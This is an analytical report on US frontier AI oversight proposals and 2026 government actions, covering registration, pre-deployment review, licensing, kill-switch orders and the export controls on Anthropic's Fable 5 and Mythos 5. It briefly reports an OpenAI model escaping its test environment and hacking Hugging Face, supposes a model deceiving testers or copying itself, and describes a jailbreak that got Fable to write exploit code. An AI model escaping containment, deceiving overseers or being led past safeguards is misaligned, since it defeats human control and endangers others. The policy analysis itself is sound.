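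The statement must give the company's identity and every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and American offices, and three contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries under the Act. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more, so one whose shares are widely held would usually have nobody to list.

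Companies would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model changed hands. They would pay a fee to cover the cost of running the register. The under secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, without their contact details.

The statement contains no information about the model. The company does not have to say what it is training, how much compute it is using, where the computers are or whether it has tested anything. A company that sells a frontier model must renew its statement by the date of the sale, but the form has no place to identify the model or report the sale.

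Section 4(k) gives the under secretary no power to reject a complete statement, although the words "may not develop" suggest a license. A company that doesn't file, lies in its filing or fails to pay the fee on time faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company counts as large if it has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so a year of penalties would add about 1 percent to the annual AI spending of a company at that threshold. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and an order that stopped a training run would worry a company more than the penalty.

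A register like this is still worth having because officials who hear that a model has escaped its developer's control need to know whom to call and who owns the company. They would have to learn everything else from other filings.

### What officials would know, and when

The FRONTIER Act requires reports about models, but they come later. U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 also focuses on the period just before release, though it would add a list of large data centers.

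| Filing | Before training | During training or internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule of 2024 | Runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answers to questions | Quarterly updates, including security measures and red-team results | Nothing tied to the release date |
| FRONTIER Act registration | Who the company is, if it already counts as large | Changes of owner, address or contact | Nothing new |
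| Other FRONTIER Act reports | Nothing | From large developers, a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months; from all, serious incidents within 72 hours | A public report on the model and any risk assessments |
| S. 5616 | Location and owner of each large data center | Reports on red-teaming and cybersecurity, at times that officials would set | Notice and test results before deployment |

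The 2024 rule's filing is the only one of these that would have notified officials of a particular training run before it began. Advance notice lets them check the company's security while there is still time to improve it, and arrange for specialists to test the finished model. By release day, someone may already have stolen the weights, or the company may have been using the model internally for months.

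The time available can be very short. A data center that just meets the test in S. 5616 (10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) could complete a threshold-size run in about 12 days at full use, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent.

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary company from the first section, files its quarterly notice under the 2024 rule on April 15. On April 20 it decides on an extra run at such a center, which lasts from May 1 to May 30. Its next notice is due on July 15, and the bureau would send its questions only after receiving that notice. Tamarack could have released the model in June. Most companies plan large runs more than ten days ahead, so the six-month forecast would usually include them, but a quarterly schedule cannot guarantee that the bureau learns of every run before the model is released.

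### Runs that cross the line late

A developer does not always know at the start how much compute a model will take, and reinforcement learning added later can push the total over the threshold. It is unclear whether the 2024 rule would have treated the initial training and the later reinforcement learning as one run or two smaller ones. The rule defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, and CCIA complained that this definition was unclear. SIIA wanted a standard way of counting operations, since companies using different methods could get different totals for the same run.

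The FRONTIER Act adds the stages together, which settles that question, but registration can still come well after the crossing. If the late crossing makes a company a large developer for the first time, it has at least 90 days to register, long enough for three more 29-day runs. If the company is already on the register, officials learn nothing about the crossing from its statement, which does not mention models.

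The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. An American law could copy this rule without requiring developers to make other filings more often.

### Runs split between sites or countries

S. 5616 counts only machines that are "physically co-located". A company with two data centers, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have to report either one, although together they exceed the limit. The model itself would still be covered, since the operations count doesn't depend on where the computers are. But officials would lose an independent way to check what the developer told them. A single center with a fifth of the threshold capacity would also go unreported, and it could finish a 10^26-operation run in about 145 days.

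In its 2024 rule, Commerce partly fixed this by dropping the condition in Biden's order that a cluster's machines be in a single data center. Sites joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second could then count as one cluster. A developer could still stay under the limit by using a slower connection and a training method that exchanges data between the sites less often.

Even a complete list of data centers would not show who is using them. Chaudhry wanted cloud companies to report the number and type of chips they hold, and developers to report which hardware they trained on. If a developer claimed a run of 8 × 10^25 operations but had used 100,000 H100s for 40 days, an official could estimate from the chip count and training time that the run took about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, assuming 40 percent utilization. Under S. 5616, the official would have only an address and an owner's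 name, which is too little to make that estimate.

The 2024 rule covered American companies, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but probably not a subsidiary incorporated abroad that trained a model there, even if its parent was American. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order told Commerce to propose a separate rule for foreign developers that rent American computers, which would require cloud companies to report the customer and the training run. The FRONTIER Act depends less on location because it covers any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, but officials would find it hard to check how much computing a developer had used abroad.

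### Filings that nobody reads

Both trade groups warned that the 2024 rule could overwhelm the bureau as well as the companies. This was a fair point, though they had an obvious interest in making it. Some of the supporters' ideas would have made the problem worse. Chaudhry wanted the bureau to receive all the raw data from red-team exercises, because averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result. That is a good reason to keep the data, but an office without biologists would learn little from transcripts about pathogens.

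S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million for a new office and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointments and pay. It would also have required the office to have staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review every incident report and every summary of internal risk that a developer submits. Ten large developers filing quarterly would produce 40 summaries a year. But the registration fee may cover only the cost of the registration subsection, which involves maintaining a list of names and addresses, so the reviews would need other funding.

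## The license itself: conditions, review and refusal

What a license can prevent depends on when the agency has to decide.

### A license to train and a license to deploy

A license to deploy controls who outside the company can use a model. Suppose the new model from Tamarack, the imaginary company in earlier examples, can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If reviewers discover this before release, they can keep the model from customers and stop Tamarack from publishing the weights, which nobody could recall afterwards.

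A license to deploy does not address theft or internal use of the model before the review. If Tamarack finishes training on November 1 and applies in January for its March launch, the model will have been on its servers for two months before an official looks at it.

Internal use has become a more pressing problem since 2023. In announcing a bill in July 2026, the Office of Rep. Lieu cited an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, that got out of the company's closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A rule about customers' access would not prevent a break-in during testing. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

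A license to train comes early enough to address theft of the model's weights and use of the model inside the company. The agency could block a training run until the company had isolated the machines that would hold the weights, limited how many people could copy the weights, and agreed to test the finished model before connecting it to anything important. Anderljung and colleagues had conditions like these in mind in 2023.

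Before a training run, reviewers have no new model to test. They can examine the company's security, plans and record with earlier models, but they cannot find out whether the new one will be good at designing pathogens. Depending on how cautious it is, an agency would refuse some runs that would have turned out harmless or approve almost any run whose paperwork is in order.

For decades, an American utility needed a permit to build a nuclear reactor and a separate license to run it, so it could spend heavily on construction before learning whether it could operate the plant. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a combined license, which settles most safety questions before construction starts. An AI regulator could not do the same, because engineers can learn a great deal about a reactor from its drawings but very little about a model from its training plan. If a law required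 one license to train a model and another to sell it, a company might spend a billion dollars on a model and then be unable to sell it.

Cole Salvador's 2024 paper *Certified Safe* proposes requiring the largest AI projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring after release.

The SAFE AI Act draft would add a check between those points by requiring tests before internal use, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The draft also includes something like a license to train. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would let officials slow a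 company down without approving each training run.

### Four conditions and a model bill

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework would require companies to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting as a condition of holding a license.

All four conditions concern the company rather than the model. Tamarack could show the oversight body a risk manual, a testing team of forty people, records of where its training data came from and a procedure for reporting accidents. Auditors could visit and confirm that everything works as described. On a literal reading of the text from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, Tamarack would still qualify even though its testing team has found the nerve agent problem, because no condition concerns what the tests find. A sensible regulator would take "risk management" to include acting on such a result,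 but the senators left that to the regulator.

They also set no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal, which is normal for an outline this short. General law would have filled some of the gap. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires them to decide license applications within a reasonable time and to give reasons for a denial. A company can challenge a refusal in court, where judges mostly ask whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had. A court can also order a slow agency to decide, but the lawsuit may well take longer than waiting for the agency's decision.

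The Center for AI Policy, which later supported Commerce's reporting rule, published a much fuller model bill in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers of systems in the higher tiers would need permits from a new agency before training and before deployment, and would have to persuade the agency that their precautions were adequate.

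The model bill also offered a fast-track exemption for tools that clearly posed little danger, such as weather forecasting software. Such an exemption matters far more in a licensing law than in a reporting law, because an unnecessary report takes a weather service a few days of staff time, while an unnecessary permit requirement keeps it from launching its product until it is approved.

### Review under S. 5616

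S. 5616, the Romney bill of December 2024, has a detailed review procedure with deadlines, grounds for refusal and an appeal. It resembles a licensing bill except in what it allows a company to do while awaiting a decision.

The head of a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a standard evaluation within a year of enactment. Tamarack would run the evaluation on its own model and submit the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy. The office could then open a review, score the results against a standard rubric, ask for more material, and decide whether Tamarack had done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

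The evaluation would measure how much a model adds to a "baseline risk", which the U.S. Senate text defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. This test is strict because it ignores what other covered models can already do. If ten of them can explain how to weaponize a toxin, an eleventh adds little danger, but the office would still compare it with a world that had none of them. Developers therefore couldn't excuse their own failings by pointing to their rivals', though the eleventh company would have a fair complaint if the other ten models stayed on sale. Models too small for the law to cover do count toward the baseline, so it would rise as they improved.

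The evaluation may not cover anything beyond those five risks. If Tamarack's model had deceived its testers or tried to copy itself to another server, the office could refuse the license only by treating that behavior as a cyber risk.

The office would have 90 days to finish its review, counted from the day it accepts the notice. The bill sets no limit on how long acceptance can take, so a busy office could delay the start of the 90 days. After finishing, it would have five days to tell Tamarack the result. It could prohibit deployment only if it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security and gave notice of that finding within the same five days, so a later prohibition might not be valid.

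Section 9 in effect forbids deploying a model that the office "has prohibited", but not one still under review. Section 8 requires Tamarack only to run the evaluation and send the notice with its findings. Read literally, the bill would let Tamarack launch the model the day after filing, while the review continued. If Tamarack had published the weights, a prohibition three months later would achieve very little.

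The burden of proof therefore falls on the government. Officials have to find a danger, and if they are late or never open a review (the bill says only that they "may"), the company can deploy. The sponsors almost certainly meant companies to wait, since they called the procedure a pre-deployment review. The bill lets the commerce secretary set timelines for the evaluation and notice, which might be enough to impose a waiting period, but putting one in the statute would be safer.

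S. 5616 would become a licensing bill with one added sentence barring deployment until the office approves. If the sentence instead barred deployment for 90 days, the bill would be more like American merger control. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court.

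If the office prohibited its model, Tamarack would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review, which would take priority over other work but could last another 90 days. It could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. That appeal would hardly be independent, because the secretary is the superior of the official who refused. Using each step in turn could take up to 95 + 95 + 90 = 280 days, not counting time spent fixing the model. The bill creates no special appeal to a court, so Tamarack would have to bring an ordinary suit under the Administrative Procedure Act.

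Oddly, the bill could punish a developer that releases a dangerous model after failing a review more severely than one that never notifies the office. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison, but the office can prohibit a model only after a review, and a review starts with the company's notice. A developer that released a dangerous model without sending the notice would face a suit by the attorney general and fines of up to $1 million a day, but not prison under this bill.

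### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Blumenthal and Hawley's next proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would assign testing to the Energy Department, whose laboratories already handle nuclear weapons secrets. A developer would have to take part in the department's testing program and hand over what the department requested, which could include training data and model weights. The penalty for deploying a covered model without complying would be at least $1 million a day, the amount S. 5616 set as the maximum.

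Government testers would run the tests, including classified ones, and try to break the model's safeguards. This removes an obvious weakness of S. 5616, in which the developer runs the test that decides its own case. But the act sets no standard that the model must meet. Tamarack would comply by cooperating, and could then launch even if the testers' report was alarming. There would be no refusal to appeal. Delay could still cause a dispute, because the act sets no time limit for the tests, and it is unclear whether a company halfway through them counts as taking part.

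The senators intended the program as a first step. Within about a year of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. Testing models before setting a safety standard is reasonable if nobody yet knows what the standard should be. Until Congress acted on the plan, though, the government could know that a model was dangerous and have no power under the act to block its release.

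### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Less than three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) named "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, who would evaluate and report risks, as one of the most promising ideas for regulation. The bill goes further by requiring government approval before release.

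A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent verification organizations would judge how a developer handles risk, and the regulator would rely on these outside assessors instead of testing models itself. Tamarack would have to satisfy the regulator before its March launch, and any doubt remaining after the assessment would count against the company. It could also have to wait twice, first for an assessor and then for the regulator. If only three assessors were qualified and seven developers finished models in the same month, some developers would have to wait for an assessor before they had anything to submit to the regulator.

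The comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives no review period for the MONITOR Act. This matters because when a company needs a license, an agency that misses its deadline keeps the model off the market unless the law treats its silence as approval.

American drug law once treated the regulator's silence as approval. From 1938 to 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected or extended the period. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the agency, doubted that it was safe but could not prove it was dangerous. Beginning in late 1960, she repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the manufacturer resubmitted it, the 60 days began again. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but in Europe and elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress ended automatic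 approval in 1962.

The episode shows that a careful official facing a deadline that favors the applicant will find fault with the paperwork. The acceptance clause in S. 5616 would allow the same tactic. Without automatic approval, officials can state their real doubts, but an understaffed agency can delay the whole industry without refusing anyone.

### Orders to stop a model

Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act*, the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a frontier model, including one that a company uses only internally. An order could therefore apply in the months between training and launch, which a license to deploy does not cover. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", with the emergency power as a strong threat behind it.

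Someone has to notice an emergency before officials can issue an emergency order. If Tamarack's model broke into another company's network on June 1, Tamarack would have until June 4 to report it to Commerce under the act's 72-hour rule for serious incidents. Officials would then have to understand what had happened and justify an order. Software can spread far through a network in three days. With a model that could help design a pathogen, there may be no incident to report until someone has used it for that purpose.

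Representative Trahan's revised version of November 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. An official who wanted to block Tamarack's launch would have to argue that the model was too dangerous without citing a binding standard, against a company that knew far more about it. The SAFE AI Act draft would make this easier because it would require models to meet government standards, and the official could cite the one that Tamarack's model had failed.

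The timing in the SAFE draft is a problem because the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act became law, while most of its other measures, including the new testing system, would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, the testing system would start around January 2029. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would have to rely on existing sources, such as voluntary testing, state incident reports and whistleblowers, to learn which one to halt.

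Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would not require a license. Companies would have to be able to carry out the order, which would be difficult for a model running in many data centers and on several cloud companies' machines. Developers cannot switch off copies of open weights on other people's computers. The Office of Rep. Lieu argued that the government needs a shutdown law because the Commerce Department had to fall back on an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

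In September, Senate negotiators were considering another combination, a draft that paired the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, Stan reported. This legal obligation to take reasonable precautions gives developers a reason to be careful with models that no official has examined, but courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt.

A regulator that licenses a product still needs the power to stop its use. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, it used its emergency powers to ground the aircraft. An AI regulator would need a similar power if users found a way around a model's safeguards after it approved the model.

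### What drug and aircraft approval can teach

Salvador's *Certified Safe* takes its basic rule from drug and aircraft regulation, where a company cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. S. 5616 and the Risk Evaluation Act are both much easier on the company than drug approval is.

| | New drug today | S. 5616 | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | The company, that the drug is safe and works | The government, that serious risks remain | The company, that it took part in testing |
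| Standard | Evidence from controlled trials, weighed for a stated use | A rubric covering five kinds of risk | None for the results |
| Length of review | A goal of 8 or 12 months for a new active ingredient | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | No limit |
| If the agency is late | The drug stays off the market | The company can release the model | Unclear |
| After a refusal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | A second review, or appeal to the commerce secretary | No power to refuse |

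Drug regulation is less strict for early trials. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Early trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and later ones hundreds or thousands, so a serious side effect may be discovered before many people have taken the drug. An AI developer could likewise open a model to 500 vetted testers, then to 50,000 customers, and report to the regulator before each expansion. This would work for a model on the company's own servers but not for open weights, which anyone can copy on the first day.

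When an aircraft design has a novel feature that existing safety rules do not cover, the Federal Aviation Administration writes special conditions for that design. An AI agency could use the same approach, but it would probably have to do so for most new models, which would take more skilled staff than applying a fixed rubric.

The 737 MAX also shows the risk of relying on a company to test its own product. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf carried out much of the certification work, and the FAA did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. S. 5616 would rely on the developer in a similar way, since the office would score an evaluation that the company had run. The office could ask for more material, but its staff would need to know what to request.

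Other parts of the comparison with drugs fail because a frontier model has no fixed use and can change often. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, but the molecule stays the same. A developer may update its model several times a year, and customers can alter it too. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the main reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly.

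A licensing law therefore needs a rule for updates. If every change requires a new approval, a company may have to wait months to release an improvement to its safeguards, but without any new approvals the license will soon describe a model that nobody uses. An AI law could copy the rule for aircraft makers, who need fresh approval for design changes that could affect safety. That rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a small amount of extra training can change a model's behavior in areas the developer never meant to touch, whereas an engineer can usually tell whether a change affects a wing. S. 5616 has no rule for updated versions. Since it treats fine-tuning as development, a cautious lawyer might tell Tamarack to file a new notice for every update.

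The lack of an agreed safety test is a harder problem. A drug trial estimates how often harm occurs among people who resemble future patients. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of people:

**3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000**

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get nerve agent instructions out of Tamarack's repaired model, and every attempt fails. The same arithmetic gives the same limit, but only if future users behave like the testers. Patients don't look for ways to make a drug damage their livers, whereas people who want the instructions will keep inventing new approaches. Once one works, they can share it, and it may then work almost every time.

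Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nuclear law requires adequate protection rather than zero risk. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a model facing a determined attacker. An AI regulator could still set a checkable standard by specifying how many specialists must try to defeat the safeguards, for how many weeks, and with how much access to the model. A license granted on that basis would certify that a serious attempt had failed, which is a weaker assurance than drug approval gives.

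## Government review of new models without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. No statute required either company to get approval before releasing a model. The government relied on an export law, requests that companies could in theory refuse, and its importance as a customer.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Earlier in the year it had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to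 the public, and Bove notes that the government's ability to switch off the company's models could put those plans at risk.

### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

- ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model";
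- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early to improve their cybersecurity.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Tamarack's hypothetical model, which can help a novice make a nerve agent, might not be covered if it were poor at hacking.

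Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review. Even the shorter period can start well before a public launch, because it comes before the release to partners. If Tamarack planned to give partners the model on February 16 and launch it publicly on March 16, the government could ask for access from January 17, 58 days before the launch.

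The order cites no law that would compel a developer to take part. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

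On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

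The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script calling Fable every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., according to the log in Willison (2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export needs a license. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds for the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim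 controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits easily, because Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. The letter depended on Commerce already having power over remote access, which a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it.

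Four House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with twelve questions. Their questions included whether Commerce had followed the statute's public notice process, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what would get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the customer could not rely on the usual claim that an agency acted unreasonably.

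The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, in the administration's account, Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. According to Bove, Politico reported that officials had also asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily.

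Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, it complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that the technique had made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and an OpenAI model, and all eight succeeded.

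Those tests are strong evidence that the code in Amazon's report added little danger, but they do not show how much more someone might have obtained by developing the technique further. Officials had more reason to worry about a weakness in Fable's safeguards than about a similar one in Haiku's, because Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

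The controls ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, which restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

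### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month. They issued no order and stated no legal basis for the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

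OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer networks.

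OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, after more testing and meetings. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review made the model safer. Altman was happy for the government to test new models if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

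### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. On August 4, officials showed it to a group of AI companies, which could not scan or photograph it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself is not.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers must store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs. Various officials conduct the review rather than a single office,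 so a company may not know whom it has to satisfy.

The framework excludes open models. A developer could therefore avoid review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions. Testers then examine something close to the final product, but earlier internal use goes unreviewed.

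The framework also has no process for telling the public about incidents before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). An OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July had made that gap obvious. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), industry figures worried that companies officials had not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed who has access to it among the things outsiders did not know.

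On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a public accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and has not delayed any model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms for companies as "police yourselves". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described it as leaving legislation possible. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

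### What CAISI tested, and with what resources

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, did the additional testing of GPT-5.6 and also tested Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, separate from the June order. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, counted five such agreements. The order does not mention CAISI. It has the National Security Agency decide which models are covered and gives Commerce only a consulting role.

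The time for testing was short. OpenAI's model was cleared on July 7, about 11 days after its limited preview began, although officials had seen it earlier. Anthropic had worked with the government and outside testers to attack Fable's original safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but CAISI had at most the 18 days that the controls lasted to test the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". If the company's account is right about the original version, it weakens the case for having pulled the model.

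The companies supplied some of the expertise. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and Anthropic promised computing power for government evaluators' tests and staff to work alongside them. This help is useful because a developer's engineers know the model best, but it leaves the government depending on the company it is checking.

Neither company's account gives the number of CAISI testers or the cost of their work. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, compared with the $50 million that S. 5616 would have authorized for its review office. The measures in the June order depend on whatever money is already available.

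### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because the administration sets the standards and decides who gets a model early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, Conner thinks, every other developer understands that the government's requests carry a threat. He warns that the system's secrecy would also let a president favor friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. He doesn't claim this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

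The White House denies that its reviews are a form of licensing. After the administration cleared GPT-5.6, an official said that no government permission "is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

That was legally correct for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could have launched without breaking any known rule. It does not describe what happened to Anthropic, which the government told by letter to apply for "an individually-validated license". For 18 days Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve foreign users, and in practice this kept Americans from using Fable too. Conner's term fits OpenAI's case only if the company reasonably feared similar treatment. It probably did, since the White House request came less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic.

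Anthropic and Conner want much the same remedy. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a model is released.

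### Speed and consistency

| Model | Restriction began | Who could use it meanwhile | General access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12, three days after release | Nobody outside Anthropic | July 1 | About 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | June 12, three days after release | Approved organizations, from June 26 | Never intended | 14 days for approved organizations |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, the planned launch day | About 20 approved companies | July 9 | 13 days |

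These delays are much shorter than the 90 days S. 5616 would allow for a review. But Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks with OpenAI, and an agency reviewing 15 models a year could not expect cabinet secretaries to spend weeks on each one. The companies also had strong reasons to settle quickly, so the dates are weak evidence of how long a contested refusal would take.

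The government treated the two companies inconsistently. Anthropic lost a product that was already on sale, with a few hours' notice, while OpenAI had a month of meetings and kept 20 customers. Officials may have had good grounds for the difference, such as the jailbreak or Anthropic's response to it. But without published criteria, neither company could have predicted how it would be treated, and other developers cannot tell from these two cases what they would have to fix.

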